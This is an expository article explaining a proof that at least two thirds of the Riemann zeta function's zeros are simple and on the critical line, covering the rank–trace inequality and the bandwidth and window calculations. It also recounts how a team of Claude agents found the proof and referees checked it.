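Without the factor $1-w$, the integral would be $\frac12$ instead of $\frac16$ and the primes would contribute $N$, as much as the smooth part. The oscillations of $P$ are on average as large as $\mu$. The kernel averages over roughly one gap between zeros, which blurs the fastest oscillations and reduces the primes' contribution from $N$ to $N/3$.

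### Pairs of different prime powers

When $n$ and $m$ are different, the product of their waves oscillates with frequency $\log n - \log m$. Its integral over a range of any length is at most

$$\frac{2}{|\log n - \log m|}.$$

For 2 and 3, this is about 4.9. For two consecutive odd numbers near 159,000, about the size of the largest prime powers used when $T$ is one million, it is about 159,000, which is a sizeable fraction of $T$. There are many pairs of nearby prime powers, and adding up absolute values using only the overall density of the primes gives a bound of the same order as $N$.

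The proof instead uses an inequality that Hugh Montgomery and Robert Vaughan published in 1974. Take distinct real numbers $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_R$, and let $\delta_r$ be the distance from $\lambda_r$ to its nearest neighbour. Then for any complex numbers $x_1, \ldots, x_R$,

$$\left|\sum_{r\ne s}\frac{x_r\,\overline{x_s}}{\lambda_r-\lambda_s}\right| \le \frac{3\pi}{2}\sum_r\frac{|x_r|^2}{\delta_r}.$$

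David Hilbert had earlier proved the case in which the $\lambda_r$ are consecutive whole numbers, with the constant $2\pi$. Issai Schur lowered the constant to $\pi$, which is the best possible.

The inequality depends on cancellation between terms whose denominators have opposite signs, positive for $\lambda_s$ just below $\lambda_r$ and negative for $\lambda_s$ just above. For the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, with every $x_r$ of absolute value 1, the absolute values of the terms add up to about 12,971. By Schur's version, the absolute value of the sum is never more than 3,142, whatever the directions of the $x_r$ in the complex plane. For $R$ numbers, the total of the absolute values grows like $2R\log R$, while Schur's bound grows like $\pi R$. The August proof needs to save a logarithmic factor of this kind.

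Here the numbers $\lambda_r$ are the logarithms of the prime powers up to $X$, and $|x_n|$ is $\Lambda(n)/\sqrt n$. (In the actual sums, one of the two factors also carries a weight from the kernel, and the inequality extends easily to that case.) The logarithms of $n$ and the next prime power differ by at least $1/2n$, so $1/\delta_n$ is at most $2n$. This cancels the $n$ in the denominator of $|x_n|^2$:

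$$\sum_{n\le X}\frac{|x_n|^2}{\delta_n} \le 2\sum_{n\le X}\Lambda(n)^2 = O(X\log X).$$

After multiplication by the kernel's weight and division by the constant in the definition of $G$, the pairs of different prime powers contribute at most a constant times $X$ to the sum of squares. Since $N$ is about $X\log X$, their share of $N$ tends to zero, but slowly. For the flat window, the bound on their contribution is roughly $6N/L$, which is 2.6% of $N$ at $T = 10^{100}$ and half of $N$ at $T = 10^6$.

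Any fixed constant would work in place of $3\pi/2$, and the best one is not known. Montgomery and Vaughan asked whether it is $\pi$, as it is for whole numbers. Yangjit showed in *On the Montgomery–Vaughan weighted generalization of Hilbert's inequality* (2022) that the existing method cannot give a constant below 3.19497. *On the optimal constant in the Montgomery-Vaughan weighted Hilbert inequality* (2026) then proved that the best constant is larger than $\pi$.

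The bound on these pairs also limits the calculation to prime powers up to about $T$. If the test functions reached up to $T^{1.1}$, the bound would be a multiple of $T^{1.1}$, which is more than $N$. The inequality is not the only obstacle, because two waves whose frequencies differ by much less than $1/T$ stay nearly in step from $T$ to $2T$, so their product doesn't average out. Neighbouring whole numbers near $X$ have logarithms about $1/X$ apart, so once $X$ is much larger than $T$, close pairs of primes begin to contribute like a prime paired with itself. Their total then depends on how often two primes lie a given distance apart, which is the subject of the Hardy–Littlewood conjectures.

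Ye avoids the inequality by using a formula for the sum of $y^\rho$ over the zeros between $T$ and $2T$. When $y$ is within $1/2$ of a whole number $n$, the only large term on the prime side comes from $n$. Each prime power therefore has its own interval of $y$, where the other prime powers contribute only to an error term. That error is small enough if $y$ stays below $T^b$ for some fixed $b < 1$, and letting $b$ approach 1 at the end gives the same constants.

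### What the calculation leaves out

The number theory in the August proof consists of the Montgomery–Vaughan inequality, Weil's explicit formula, von Mangoldt's count of the zeros, Stirling's estimate for the gamma factor, and bounds of Chebyshev and Mertens for sums over primes. The most recent of these dates from 1974. Anthropic described the success of the prime calculation as "no surprise in analytic number theory". The calculation is essentially the one Montgomery made in 1973, which needed the Riemann hypothesis only to interpret the zeros.

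The argument uses no mollifier, because it never evens out the size of zeta. It also uses no zero-density estimate and no zero-free region, a part of the critical strip in which zeta provably has no zeros.

Baluyot and colleagues used a zero-free region in their unconditional version of Montgomery's theorem. Their sum contains the damping factor $w$, which falls off only like the inverse square of the distance between two zeros. Without the region, their estimates could not rule out an error of about $T(\log T)^3$, larger than $N$, from zeros close to the edges of the strip. The region found by Korobov and Vinogradov reduces this bound to a multiple of $T$. In the August proof, the smooth ends of the window make the contribution of distant zeros fall off faster, so the error is small even if some zeros lie very close to the edges of the strip.

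### How the result depends on the bandwidth

The bandwidth $\lambda$ measures how far into the primes the test functions reach. So far it has been 1. For a smaller value, the window has length $L = \lambda\log(T/2\pi)$ and the proof uses prime powers up to $(T/2\pi)^\lambda$. With the flat window, the same calculation gives

$$\text{sum of squares of } G = \left(\frac1\lambda + \frac\lambda3 + o(1)\right)N.$$

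As $\lambda$ decreases, the term $\lambda/3$ falls because fewer prime powers contribute. The term $1/\lambda$ rises because a shorter window has a coarser grid, with only about $\lambda N$ test functions. The trace is still about $N$, so the eigenvalues average $1/\lambda$. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, when it is $\lambda N\cdot(1/\lambda)^2 = N/\lambda$.

As in Montgomery's argument, a sum of squares of $CN$ leads to a proportion of at least $2 - C$, though here through an inequality about eigenvalues. The proportion of zeros that are simple and on the critical line is therefore at least

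$$2 - \frac1\lambda - \frac\lambda3$$

in the limit.

| Bandwidth $\lambda$ | Largest prime powers used at $T = 10^{12}$ | Sum of squares divided by $N$ | Proportion simple and on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | about 399,000 | 13/6 = 2.167 | nothing |
| 3/4 | about 252 million | 19/12 = 1.583 | 5/12 = 41.67% |
| 0.9 | about 12 billion | 1.411 | 58.9% |
| 1 | about 159 billion | 4/3 = 1.333 | 2/3 = 66.67% |

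At $\lambda = 1/2$ the formula gives $-1/6$, which gives no information about the zeros. It becomes positive once $\lambda$ exceeds $3 - \sqrt6$, or about 0.55, a threshold that appears in an earlier version of Alpöge and Furman's paper, dated 10 August 2026. At $\lambda = 3/4$ it gives exactly 5/12, or about 41.67%. This is already above the old record of 40.75% for zeros that are both simple and on the line, and by coincidence it is just below the old record of 41.73% for zeros on the line. The proportion keeps rising up to $\lambda = 1$, so the best choice is the largest bandwidth the prime calculation allows.

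### Choosing the window

The shape of the window offers another small gain. Write the square of the window as $\varphi(u)^2 = \psi(u/L)$, so that $\psi$ is a positive, even function on the interval from $-\frac12$ to $\frac12$. (The smooth ends of $\varphi$ take up a fraction of its length that shrinks like $1/L$, so they don't affect the limit.) At bandwidth 1, the sum of squares is then $R(\psi)N$ in the limit, where

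$$R(\psi) = \frac{\displaystyle\int\psi(u)^2\,du + \iint|u-v|\,\psi(u)\,\psi(v)\,du\,dv}{\displaystyle\left(\int\psi(u)\,du\right)^2}.$$

The single integral in the numerator is the smooth part, and the double integral comes from the prime powers. Multiplying $\psi$ by a constant doesn't change $R$, so we can scale $\psi$ to have integral 1, like a probability density. The double integral is then the average distance between two points picked at random according to $\psi$. For the flat window, $\psi = 1$, that average is $\frac13$, the single integral is 1, and $R = \frac43$.

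The two parts favour different shapes. Among densities on this interval, the flat one has the smallest integral of $\psi^2$, but a density with more weight near the centre has a smaller average distance. To find the best compromise, change $\psi$ by a small function $\eta$ whose integral is 0. To first order, $R$ changes by

$$2\int\eta(u)\,J(u)\,du, \qquad J(u) = \psi(u) + \int|u-v|\,\psi(v)\,dv.$$

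At the minimum this must be 0 for every such $\eta$, which means that $J$ is constant. Differentiating $\int|u-v|\psi(v)\,dv$ twice gives $2\psi(u)$, so a constant $J$ requires

$$\psi'' = -2\psi.$$

The even solutions are multiples of $\cos(\sqrt2\,u)$. This is the choice that Montgomery and Taylor made in the 1970s.

The converse is just as short, and it also gives the value of $R$. If $\psi'' = -2\psi$, then $J'' = 0$, so the graph of $J$ is a straight line. Since $J$ is even, the line is horizontal. Its height is easiest to find at the endpoint $u = \frac12$, as Ye does. Every point of the interval lies to the left of $\frac12$, and a symmetric density has its mean at 0, so the average distance from $\frac12$ is exactly $\frac12$. The density with integral 1 is

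$$\psi(u) = \frac{\cos(\sqrt2\,u)}{\sqrt2\,\sin(1/\sqrt2)},$$

and its value at the endpoint is $\frac1{\sqrt2}\cot\frac1{\sqrt2}$. Therefore $J$ equals $\frac12 + \frac1{\sqrt2}\cot\frac1{\sqrt2}$ everywhere. Multiplying $J$ by $\psi$ and integrating gives the numerator of $R$, and because $J$ is constant and $\psi$ has integral 1, the result is the same constant:

$$R = \frac12 + \frac1{\sqrt2}\cot\frac1{\sqrt2} = 1.3275.$$

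The cosine minimizes $R$. For a change $\eta$ of any size, the first-order term is 0 and the remaining change in $R$ is $\int\eta^2 - 2\int H^2$, where $H$ is the integral of $\eta$ from the left endpoint. Since $H$ is 0 at both ends of an interval of length 1, $\int H^2$ is at most $\int\eta^2/\pi^2$ by a standard inequality, so $R$ can only increase. Lamzouri cites a 2017 theorem for the same conclusion, as do Alpöge and Furman.

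The cosine window differs little from the flat one, since $\psi$ falls only to 76% of its central value at the ends. The cosine window raises the smooth part from 1 to 1.0061 and lowers the primes' contribution from 0.3333 to 0.3214. The total falls by 0.0058, which raises the proven proportion from 66.67% to 67.25%.

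## The inequality that counts the zeros on the line

With the flat window, the matrix $G$ has trace $N$ and sum of squares $\frac43N$, up to errors that vanish as a proportion of $N$. Suppose again that $N = 600$, and ignore those errors. If all 600 zeros were off the line, they would form at most 300 pairs, so $G$ would have at most 300 positive eigenvalues. The positive eigenvalues would have to add up to at least 600, because negative ones only lower the trace. Their average would be at least 2, so their squares would add up to at least 1,200. But the primes give a sum of squares of 800, so some of the zeros must be on the line.

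The proof turns this comparison into a count. From here on, $G$ means only the contribution of the zeros with heights in or very near the range from $T$ to $2T$. The limits on rank and positive index hold exactly for this part, and leaving out the distant zeros hardly changes the trace or the sum of squares.

### One half from Cauchy–Schwarz

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of $n$ numbers is at most $n$ times the sum of their squares. Let $n_+$ be the number of positive eigenvalues of $G$. They add up to at least $N$, and their squares add up to at most $\frac43N$, so

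$$N^2 \le n_+\cdot\tfrac43N, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n_+ \ge \tfrac34N.$$

For $N = 600$, there are at least 450 positive eigenvalues.

Write $s_1$ for the number of simple zeros on the line, $s_2$ for the number of distinct multiple zeros on the line, and $p$ for the number of distinct off-line pairs. Each of these zeros or pairs adds at most one to the positive index. A multiple zero counts at least twice in $N$, and so does a pair. Therefore

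$$n_+ \le s_1 + s_2 + p \qquad\text{and}\qquad N \ge s_1 + 2s_2 + 2p.$$

Doubling the first inequality and subtracting the second gives

$$s_1 \ge 2n_+ - N \ge \tfrac12N.$$

In the example, $2\times450 - 600 = 300$, so at least half the zeros are simple and on the line. This beats the old records for both simple zeros on the line and all zeros on the line. According to the log in Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*, this was the first bound Claude found. The better window raises the bound only to 50.66%.

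The bound on $n_+$ can be far below the true value. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* describes a numerical test on the actual zeros between heights 600 and 1,200. All 436 eigenvalues were positive, but Cauchy–Schwarz guaranteed only $0.744N$ of them.

It also allows cases that the structure of $G$ makes unlikely. If $G$ had exactly 450 positive eigenvalues, they would all have to equal $\frac43$. But if there were 300 simple zeros on the line and 150 off-line pairs, the simple zeros would contribute at most 300 to the trace, since each adds at most 1. The pairs would have to contribute the remaining 300 or more with at most 150 positive eigenvalues, which would therefore average at least 2. If the vectors of the simple zeros were perpendicular to those of the pairs, the sum of squares would be at least $300 + 600 = 900$, which is more than 800.

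The eigenvalues are not always whole numbers, because the vectors of neighbouring zeros overlap. The overlap produces eigenvalues such as 1.64 and 0.36, and Anthropic points out that this happens for a positive proportion of the zeros. If the eigenvalues were whole numbers, the inequality $m^2 \ge 3m - 2$ would apply to them as it does to multiplicities, and would give at least 500 positive eigenvalues instead of 450. The same count would then give $2\times500 - 600 = 400$ simple zeros on the line, or two thirds. The proof gets around the overlap by separating the simple zeros on the line from everything else.

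### What happens without overlaps

Suppose that the contributions of different zeros don't overlap, counting each off-line pair as a single contribution. The eigenvalues of $G$ are then the eigenvalues of the separate contributions. The table gives some of these, with the off-line pairs taken near height one million.

| Contribution | Zeros counted | Eigenvalues | Sum of squares | Twice the zeros, minus the sum of squares |
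|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple zero on the line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double zero on the line | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Triple zero on the line | 3 | 3 | 9 | −3 |
| Pair at 0.51 and 0.49 | 2 | 2.002 and −0.002 | 4.01 | −0.01 |
| Pair at 0.7 and 0.3 | 2 | 3.27 and −1.27 | 12.3 | −8.3 |

Only a simple zero on the line has a positive number in the last column, and that number is 1. Adding up the column over all the zeros therefore gives

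$$s_1 \ge 2N - (\text{sum of squares of } G).$$

For $N = 600$ this is $1{,}200 - 800 = 400$.

This simple proof does not work when there are overlaps, because they can lower the sum of squares. The pair at 0.7 and 0.3 has an eigenvalue of −1.27. If the vector of a simple zero on the line pointed along the corresponding eigenvector, the two contributions would combine to $1 - 1.27 = -0.27$, whose square is only 0.07, whereas the separate squares add up to 2.61. The sum of squares of $G$ could therefore be smaller than the table suggests. The next inequality shows that the bound on $s_1$ still holds.

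### The rank–trace inequality

Write $\|A\|^2$ for the sum of squares of a matrix $A$. Let $P$ and $Q$ be symmetric matrices of the same size, such that $P$ has no negative eigenvalues and $Q$ has at most $b$ positive ones. The rank–trace inequality states that

$$\operatorname{rank}P \ge 2\operatorname{tr}P + 4\operatorname{tr}Q - 4b - \|P+Q\|^2.$$

Its proof uses two facts about real numbers, which follow from $(x-1)^2 \ge 0$ and $(x-2)^2 \ge 0$:

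$$x^2 \ge 2x - 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x^2 \ge 4x - 4.$$

The first holds with equality at $x = 1$, the eigenvalue of an isolated simple zero on the line, and the second at $x = 2$, the eigenvalue of an isolated double zero.

First split $Q$ into $Q_+ - Q_-$. The matrix $Q_+$ keeps the positive eigenvalues of $Q$, and $Q_-$ keeps the negative ones with their signs reversed, so neither matrix has a negative eigenvalue. For symmetric matrices, $\|A+B\|^2 = \|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2 + 2\operatorname{tr}(AB)$. Since $Q_+$ and $Q_-$ act in perpendicular directions, $\operatorname{tr}(Q_+Q_-) = 0$, and

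$$\|P+Q\|^2 = \|Q_+\|^2 + 2\operatorname{tr}(PQ_+) + \Big[\|P\|^2 - 2\operatorname{tr}(PQ_-) + \|Q_-\|^2\Big].$$

The term $\operatorname{tr}(PQ_+)$ is never negative. If $u_i$ are perpendicular unit eigenvectors of $P$ with eigenvalues $a_i$, then $\operatorname{tr}(PQ_+)$ is the sum of $a_i\,(u_i\cdot Q_+u_i)$, and both factors are at least 0. Dropping this term therefore cannot increase the right-hand side.

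The term $-2\operatorname{tr}(PQ_-)$ is the dangerous one, since it represents the cancellation in the example with −1.27. John von Neumann's trace inequality limits it. List the eigenvalues of $P$ in decreasing order as $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, and those of $Q_-$ in decreasing order as $c_1, c_2, \ldots$. Then

$$\operatorname{tr}(PQ_-) \le \sum_i a_ic_i.$$

For given eigenvalues, the trace $\operatorname{tr}(PQ_-)$ is largest when the two matrices have the same eigenvectors and their eigenvalues are paired in order of size. Let $u_i$ and $w_j$ be orthonormal eigenvectors of $P$ and $Q_-$, with eigenvalues $a_i$ and $c_j$. Then the trace is the sum of $a_ic_j(u_i\cdot w_j)^2$ over all $i$ and $j$. The numbers $(u_i\cdot w_j)^2$ add up to 1 in every row and every column, so by a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff, the trace is a weighted average of the sums obtained by matching the $a$'s with the $c$'s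 one to one. It therefore can't exceed the largest of these sums, which pairs the $a$'s and $c$'s in order of size.

The square bracket is therefore at least $\sum_i(a_i - c_i)^2$. Let $r$ be the rank of $P$, so that only $a_1, \ldots, a_r$ are nonzero. Applying $x^2 \ge 2x - 1$ to the first $r$ terms and dropping the rest gives

$$\sum_i(a_i-c_i)^2 \ge \sum_{i\le r}(2a_i - 2c_i - 1) \ge 2\operatorname{tr}P - 2\operatorname{tr}Q_- - r.$$

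For $Q_+$, which has at most $b$ nonzero eigenvalues, $x^2 \ge 4x - 4$ gives

$$\|Q_+\|^2 \ge 4\operatorname{tr}Q_+ - 4b.$$

Adding the two bounds,

$$\|P+Q\|^2 \ge 2\operatorname{tr}P + 4\operatorname{tr}Q_+ - 2\operatorname{tr}Q_- - r - 4b.$$

Because $\operatorname{tr}Q = \operatorname{tr}Q_+ - \operatorname{tr}Q_-$, the two middle terms equal $4\operatorname{tr}Q + 2\operatorname{tr}Q_-$, which is at least $4\operatorname{tr}Q$. Replacing them with $4\operatorname{tr}Q$ and moving $r$ to the other side gives the rank–trace inequality.

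The last replacement weakens the inequality by $2\operatorname{tr}Q_-$, twice the sum of the absolute values of the negative eigenvalues of $Q$. The inequality is therefore far from an equality when $Q$ has large negative eigenvalues, regardless of how their eigenvectors overlap with $P$.

Anthropic's informal note for experts has another proof, which avoids von Neumann's inequality. It keeps $P$ fixed and rotates $Q$, replacing it with $UQU^{\mathsf T}$ for different rotations $U$. The traces, the rank of $P$ and the number of positive eigenvalues of $Q$ stay the same, so only $\|P+Q\|^2$ changes. Some rotation makes it as small as possible. At that point $PQ = QP$, since otherwise a small further rotation would lower it. Two symmetric matrices that commute have a common set of perpendicular eigenvectors. In each of those directions, $P$ has an eigenvalue $a \ge 0$, $Q$ has an eigenvalue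 $q$, and their sum has the eigenvalue $a + q$. There are only three cases to check:

| Case | Lower bound for $(a+q)^2$ |
|---|---|
| $q > 0$ | $4(a+q) - 4 \ge 2a + 4q - 4$ |
| $q \le 0$ and $a > 0$ | $2(a+q) - 1 \ge 2a + 4q - 1$ |
| $q \le 0$ and $a = 0$ | $0 \ge 2a + 4q$ |

The first case occurs at most $b$ times and the second at most $\operatorname{rank}P$ times, so adding up the bounds gives the inequality again.

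### Two thirds of the zeros

Now let $P$ be the part of $G$ that comes from the simple zeros on the line, and let $Q$ be everything else, namely the multiple zeros on the line and the off-line pairs. The matrix $P$ has no negative eigenvalues, and its rank and trace are both at most $s_1$. By the argument from Sylvester's law, $Q$ has at most $s_2 + p$ positive eigenvalues, one for each multiple zero and each pair. The rank–trace inequality gives

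$$s_1 \ge \operatorname{rank}P \ge 2\operatorname{tr}P + 4\operatorname{tr}Q - 4(s_2+p) - \tfrac43N.$$

How the trace divides between $P$ and $Q$ is unknown, but the two parts add up to $N$. Replacing $\operatorname{tr}Q$ with $N - \operatorname{tr}P$ turns the right-hand side into

$$4N - 2\big[\operatorname{tr}P + 2(s_2+p)\big] - \tfrac43N.$$

The square bracket is at most $s_1 + 2s_2 + 2p$, which is at most $N$. Therefore

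$$s_1 \ge 4N - 2N - \tfrac43N = \tfrac23N.$$

For $N = 600$, this is $2{,}400 - 1{,}200 - 800 = 400$. The cosine window replaces $\frac43$ with 1.3275 and gives 67.25%.

The proof uses only the rank and trace of $P$, so it isn't affected by the overlap between simple zeros, which gives $P$ eigenvalues such as 1.64 and 0.36. This calculation also doesn't use the trace of any individual pair, which can be far from 2 near the ends of the grid.

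If $P$ contained all the zeros on the line, the same steps would show that at least $\frac23N$ distinct zeros lie on the line, but not that they are simple. Putting the multiple zeros in $Q$ instead gives the same bound for the simple zeros alone, because a multiple zero, like an off-line pair, counts at least twice in $N$ and adds at most one positive eigenvalue.

The inequality also depends on the scale of the matrix. An earlier version of Alpöge and Furman's paper proves a more general form, in which the two facts about squares are equalities at $x = t/2$ and $x = t$ instead of at 1 and 2. With that form, the rest of the argument gives the proportion

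$$2 - \frac{4/3}{t - t^2/4}$$

for $t$ between 0 and 4. The denominator is largest at $t = 2$, where it equals 1, so the original choice is the best one.

### How this replaces Montgomery's positivity

Montgomery's lower bound for the number of simple zeros was $2N - D$, and he needed nonnegative weights to show that $D$, the number of coinciding pairs, is at most the total of $\frac43N$. The rank–trace inequality goes directly to

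$$s_1 \ge 2N - (\text{the whole total}),$$

without bounding $D$ or discarding any pairs. In the earlier example, where the total of 800 was made up of 1,100 and −300, the new inequality guarantees 400 simple zeros instead of 100, all of them on the line.

The proof still needs a quantity that can't be negative, and the eigenvalues provide one. The matrices $G$, $P$ and $Q$ are real and symmetric wherever the zeros are, so all their eigenvalues are real and the squares $(x-1)^2$ and $(x-2)^2$ in the proof can't be negative.

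However, an eigenvalue usually doesn't correspond to a single zero, so a bound on eigenvalues alone wouldn't show where the zeros are. The limits on the rank of $P$ and the positive eigenvalues of $Q$ connect the eigenvalues to the locations of the zeros. Lamzouri later proved the same inequality for $s_1$ using functions instead of matrices, again without requiring the individual terms to be nonnegative.

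### Five sixths for distinct zeros

The bound for distinct zeros comes from the same calculation, stopped one step earlier. Before using the limit on $N$, the inequality was

$$s_1 \ge 4N - 2\operatorname{tr}P - 4(s_2+p) - \tfrac43N.$$

Since $\operatorname{tr}P \le s_1$, this implies

$$3s_1 + 4s_2 + 4p \ge \tfrac83N.$$

Subtracting $s_1 + 2s_2 + 2p \le N$ leaves

$$2(s_1+s_2+p) \ge \tfrac53N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s_1+s_2+p \ge \tfrac56N.$$

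In the example, the three lines are $3s_1 + 4s_2 + 4p \ge 1{,}600$, $2(s_1+s_2+p) \ge 1{,}000$, and $s_1+s_2+p \ge 500$. The two members of a pair are different points, so the number of distinct zeros is $s_1 + s_2 + 2p$, which is also at least 500. Any off-line pair would raise this bound by one. The cosine window raises the proportion from 83.33% to 83.62%.

The coefficients 3 and 4 let the proof recover the strength of $m^2 \ge 3m - 2$ without requiring whole-number eigenvalues. For multiplicities, the corresponding statements are $m^2 = 4m - 3$ when $m = 1$ and $m^2 \ge 4m - 4$ when $m \ge 2$. Under the Riemann hypothesis, summing these over the distinct zeros and using $N \ge s_1 + 2s_2$ gives the same five-sixths bound, which Alpöge and Furman credit to Conrey, Amit Ghosh and Gonek. The matrix argument puts the simple zeros in $P$ and the others in $Q$, so it can treat them differently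 without knowing the individual eigenvalues.

Cauchy–Schwarz alone gives a weaker result here too. It guarantees 450 positive eigenvalues and therefore only 450 distinct zeros, or three quarters.

### The case that meets the bound exactly

Alpöge and Furman show that no better bound follows from the same information. An example is a set of 400 simple zeros and 100 double zeros, all on the line and with perpendicular vectors. The matrix then has 400 eigenvalues equal to 1 and 100 equal to 2, so its trace is $400 + 200 = 600$ and its sum of squares is $400 + 400 = 800$. Exactly two thirds of the zeros are simple and on the line, and exactly 500 zeros are distinct. Every inequality in the two derivations becomes an equality. The same combination of simple and double zeros limits Montgomery's argument under the Riemann hypothesis.

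Near height one million, replacing the 100 double zeros with 100 pairs of simple zeros with real parts 0.51 and 0.49, again without overlaps, would leave the trace at 600 and raise the sum of squares only from 800 to about 801. Moving the pairs closer to the line brings the sum of squares as near to 800 as one likes. The trace and the sum of squares therefore aren't enough to distinguish 600 zeros on the line, of which 200 belong to double zeros, from 400 on the line and 200 just off it. The bound of two thirds is still exact in the limit for the second arrangement, but the bound of five sixths isn't, because all 600 zeros are distinct.

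Here "close" means close relative to the average gap between zeros, which shrinks as the height grows. Near height $10^{100}$, an isolated pair with real parts 0.51 and 0.49 would add about 11 to the sum of squares, compared with 4 for a double zero. At that height, a pair would have to be much closer to the line to add about as much as a double zero.

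## How the proof was found and checked

The rank–trace inequality came out of an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Claude worked in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, which lets it run commands, read and write files, and start copies of itself, called agents, to work on separate tasks.

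In the first session, in late July 2026, Claude generated about 650 ideas and had copies of itself attack each one as hostile reviewers. The 106 ideas that survived were consistent as far as they went, but none was even a partial proof. According to Alpöge and Furman, Sumner opened the second session in early August by telling Claude to resume and to "take a big leap of faith in your capabilities". Claude read through the 106 ideas and found that each was a known theorem restated, a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a finite numerical check, or close to a tautology. It replied, "That's not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder," and refused to report the hypothesis as solved without a proof that survived the same review. When Sumner pressed it again, it agreed to make a full attempt and to report honestly whatever was left at the end.

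Most of the detail about the second session comes from two documents that Anthropic released. Claude wrote the first, *How the two-thirds argument was found*, from the logs, and no human edited it. The second is an annotated transcript of the agent that reached one half. It omits the model's private reasoning, so some of the decisive steps appear only as a long pause followed by a result.

### Sixty agents

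One copy of Claude, the coordinator, talked to Sumner and ran the second session but did almost no mathematics itself. It wrote each agent a brief with a target, a list of files to read and usually a forecast of the outcome, and the agent saw nothing else. Agents had to name the first step they couldn't justify and test their ideas on functions for which the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis is false.

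The coordinator launched 60 agents. Anthropic's history sorts them by what they turned out to be for:

| Purpose | Agents |
|---|---|
| The two key mathematical steps | 2 |
| Attempts on the Riemann hypothesis that failed or went unused | 30 |
| Work that was useful to the paper but not part of the proof | 6 |
| Other results and tools | 7 |
| Checking | 13 |
| Searching the literature | 1 |
| Writing the paper | 1 |

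Sumner interrupted two of the 30 attempts before they ran. Eight of the 13 checkers worked on this theorem, and the other five worked on side results. According to Anthropic's announcement, 13 agents contributed ideas to the two that took the key steps. That figure seems to be the sum of the six and the seven in the table, which would make it too high, because several of the seven worked on unrelated problems.

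Claude produced about 31 million output tokens (word fragments) over the two sessions. In the second session, the agents ran 2,400 shell commands and downloaded 54 papers. The final draft came about 38 hours after Sumner's first message, and the whole conversation lasted 54 hours.

### An empty bound and its opposite

Almost every approach tried on the first day failed. One agent, R4, looked for a structure that would automatically make Weil's form nonnegative. It found instead that the prime-side density of zeros, essentially the function $\nu$ in the sum-of-squares calculation, was negative on 21% to 38% of the critical line in the ranges it computed. An operator built from this density had between 33 and 153 negative eigenvalues. The coordinator reported this to Sumner as an obstacle and did nothing with it for twelve hours.

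On the evening of 3 August, Sumner asked for "more ideas and directions", and the coordinator now found a possible use for the negative eigenvalues in a theorem of Lev Pontryagin, Mark Krein and Heinz Langer about spaces in which some vectors have negative squared length. If such a space has $\kappa$ independent negative directions, then a self-adjoint operator on it (the analogue of a symmetric matrix) has at most $\kappa$ pairs of non-real eigenvalues. If we write the zeros as $\rho = \frac12 + iz$, the off-line zeros also correspond to conjugate pairs of non-real $z$. The coordinator therefore aimed to use the primes to show that Weil's form has few negative eigenvalues on a finite family of test functions, and therefore that there are few off-line pairs.

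It gave this task to an agent called E2, which started at 21:29 UTC and concluded within fifty minutes that the plan could not work. Over all test functions, the number of negative directions equals the number of distinct off-line pairs. A finite family of test functions can miss some pairs but can't create extra ones, so its negative index is a lower bound for the number of pairs, and the plan needed an upper bound. R4's negative eigenvalues didn't help, because R4's operator was not a restriction of Weil's form. When E2 computed the correct matrices, using prime powers up to one million, it found no negative eigenvalues.

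While testing these matrices, E2 added a column to its script for the proportion of eigenvalues that must be positive, given only the trace and the sum of squares. At 23:48, after 37 minutes with almost no output, it wrote a complete argument under the heading "THE DUAL USE OF INERTIA". The argument used the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to count the positive eigenvalues, which showed that at least half the zeros lie on the critical line. The negative eigenvalues gave no useful bound.

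If the argument was correct, the guaranteed number of positive eigenvalues would approach 75% of $N$. E2 calculated this share using only primes and got 76.6% at height 10,000, 76.2% at 50,000 and 75.7% at one million. It then listed ways it might be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new". It returned its report at 01:03, marked the outcome as partial and asked for referees.

Claude's change of subject was less deliberate than Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* suggested. The article reported that Claude quickly gave up on the hypothesis and turned to a similar-sounding question, but Alpöge and Furman write that the search wasn't directed at proportions of zeros until after the first referees had examined the one-half claim. E2's brief did mention a new proof that a positive proportion of zeros lie on the line as a possible goal, and E2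 found a different way to reach it.

### Three referees and a gap

The coordinator told Sumner that the claim was extraordinary and added, "my prior is that it's wrong". Within ten minutes it had launched three referees. It gave each one a different possible failure to look for, and none could read the others' work.

Referee A asked whether zeros far outside the range from $T$ to $2T$ could add positive eigenvalues. It built artificial examples with no zeros on the line and hundreds of off-line zeros crowded around the ends of the range, and the method never wrongly reported a zero on the line. Referee B looked for a hidden use of the Riemann hypothesis in the prime calculation and found none. Referee C checked the signs and the counting, and wrote its own program for the explicit formula. It also noticed that the same reasoning shows that at least three quarters of the zeros are distinct,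 and therefore that at least half are simple.

All three accepted the part they had examined, but A found a gap in the written proof. E2 had made a false assumption about the matrix of overlaps between the test functions. A suggested leaving that matrix out, since counting positive eigenvalues doesn't require perpendicular test functions. B noticed the same gap independently, and a fourth referee, D, turned A's suggestion into a proof with explicit error terms. Alpöge and Furman's appendix credits D with the simplification, but Anthropic's history, which follows the logs, credits A.

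Another agent, given only the statement of the prime-side result and told not to read E2's proof, proved it in two different ways. The agent searching the literature found that Baluyot and colleagues had already published the result, but it found no earlier use of positive eigenvalues together with the sum of squares.

### Push it to two thirds

While another agent was writing up the one-half theorem, Sumner asked whether the paper proved or disproved the Riemann hypothesis, and the coordinator answered that it did neither. When asked to guess Sumner's next request, the coordinator said he would want two thirds, and three minutes later he wrote "Push it to 2/3".

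The coordinator saw two possible approaches. Improving the window raised the bound only to 50.66%. The other approach was to use more information about the off-line pairs, and the coordinator gave this task to an agent called E2-pairs. In its brief, the coordinator set out Montgomery's argument with whole-number multiplicities and pointed out that E2 had lost some of its strength by working with eigenvalues, which need not be whole numbers. It recommended recovering that strength from higher powers of the matrix. A different agent soon showed that the traces of those powers cannot be obtained unconditionally from the primes in the range where they would help.

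E2-pairs ignored the recommendation. It was silent for 91 minutes, spent about an hour on numerical experiments, and then wrote down the rank–trace inequality with a five-line proof. Four minutes later, a technical fault stopped it mid-sentence, before it applied the inequality to the zeros. The coordinator found the file, checked the proof line by line and restarted the agent, which reached the two-thirds result eleven minutes later.

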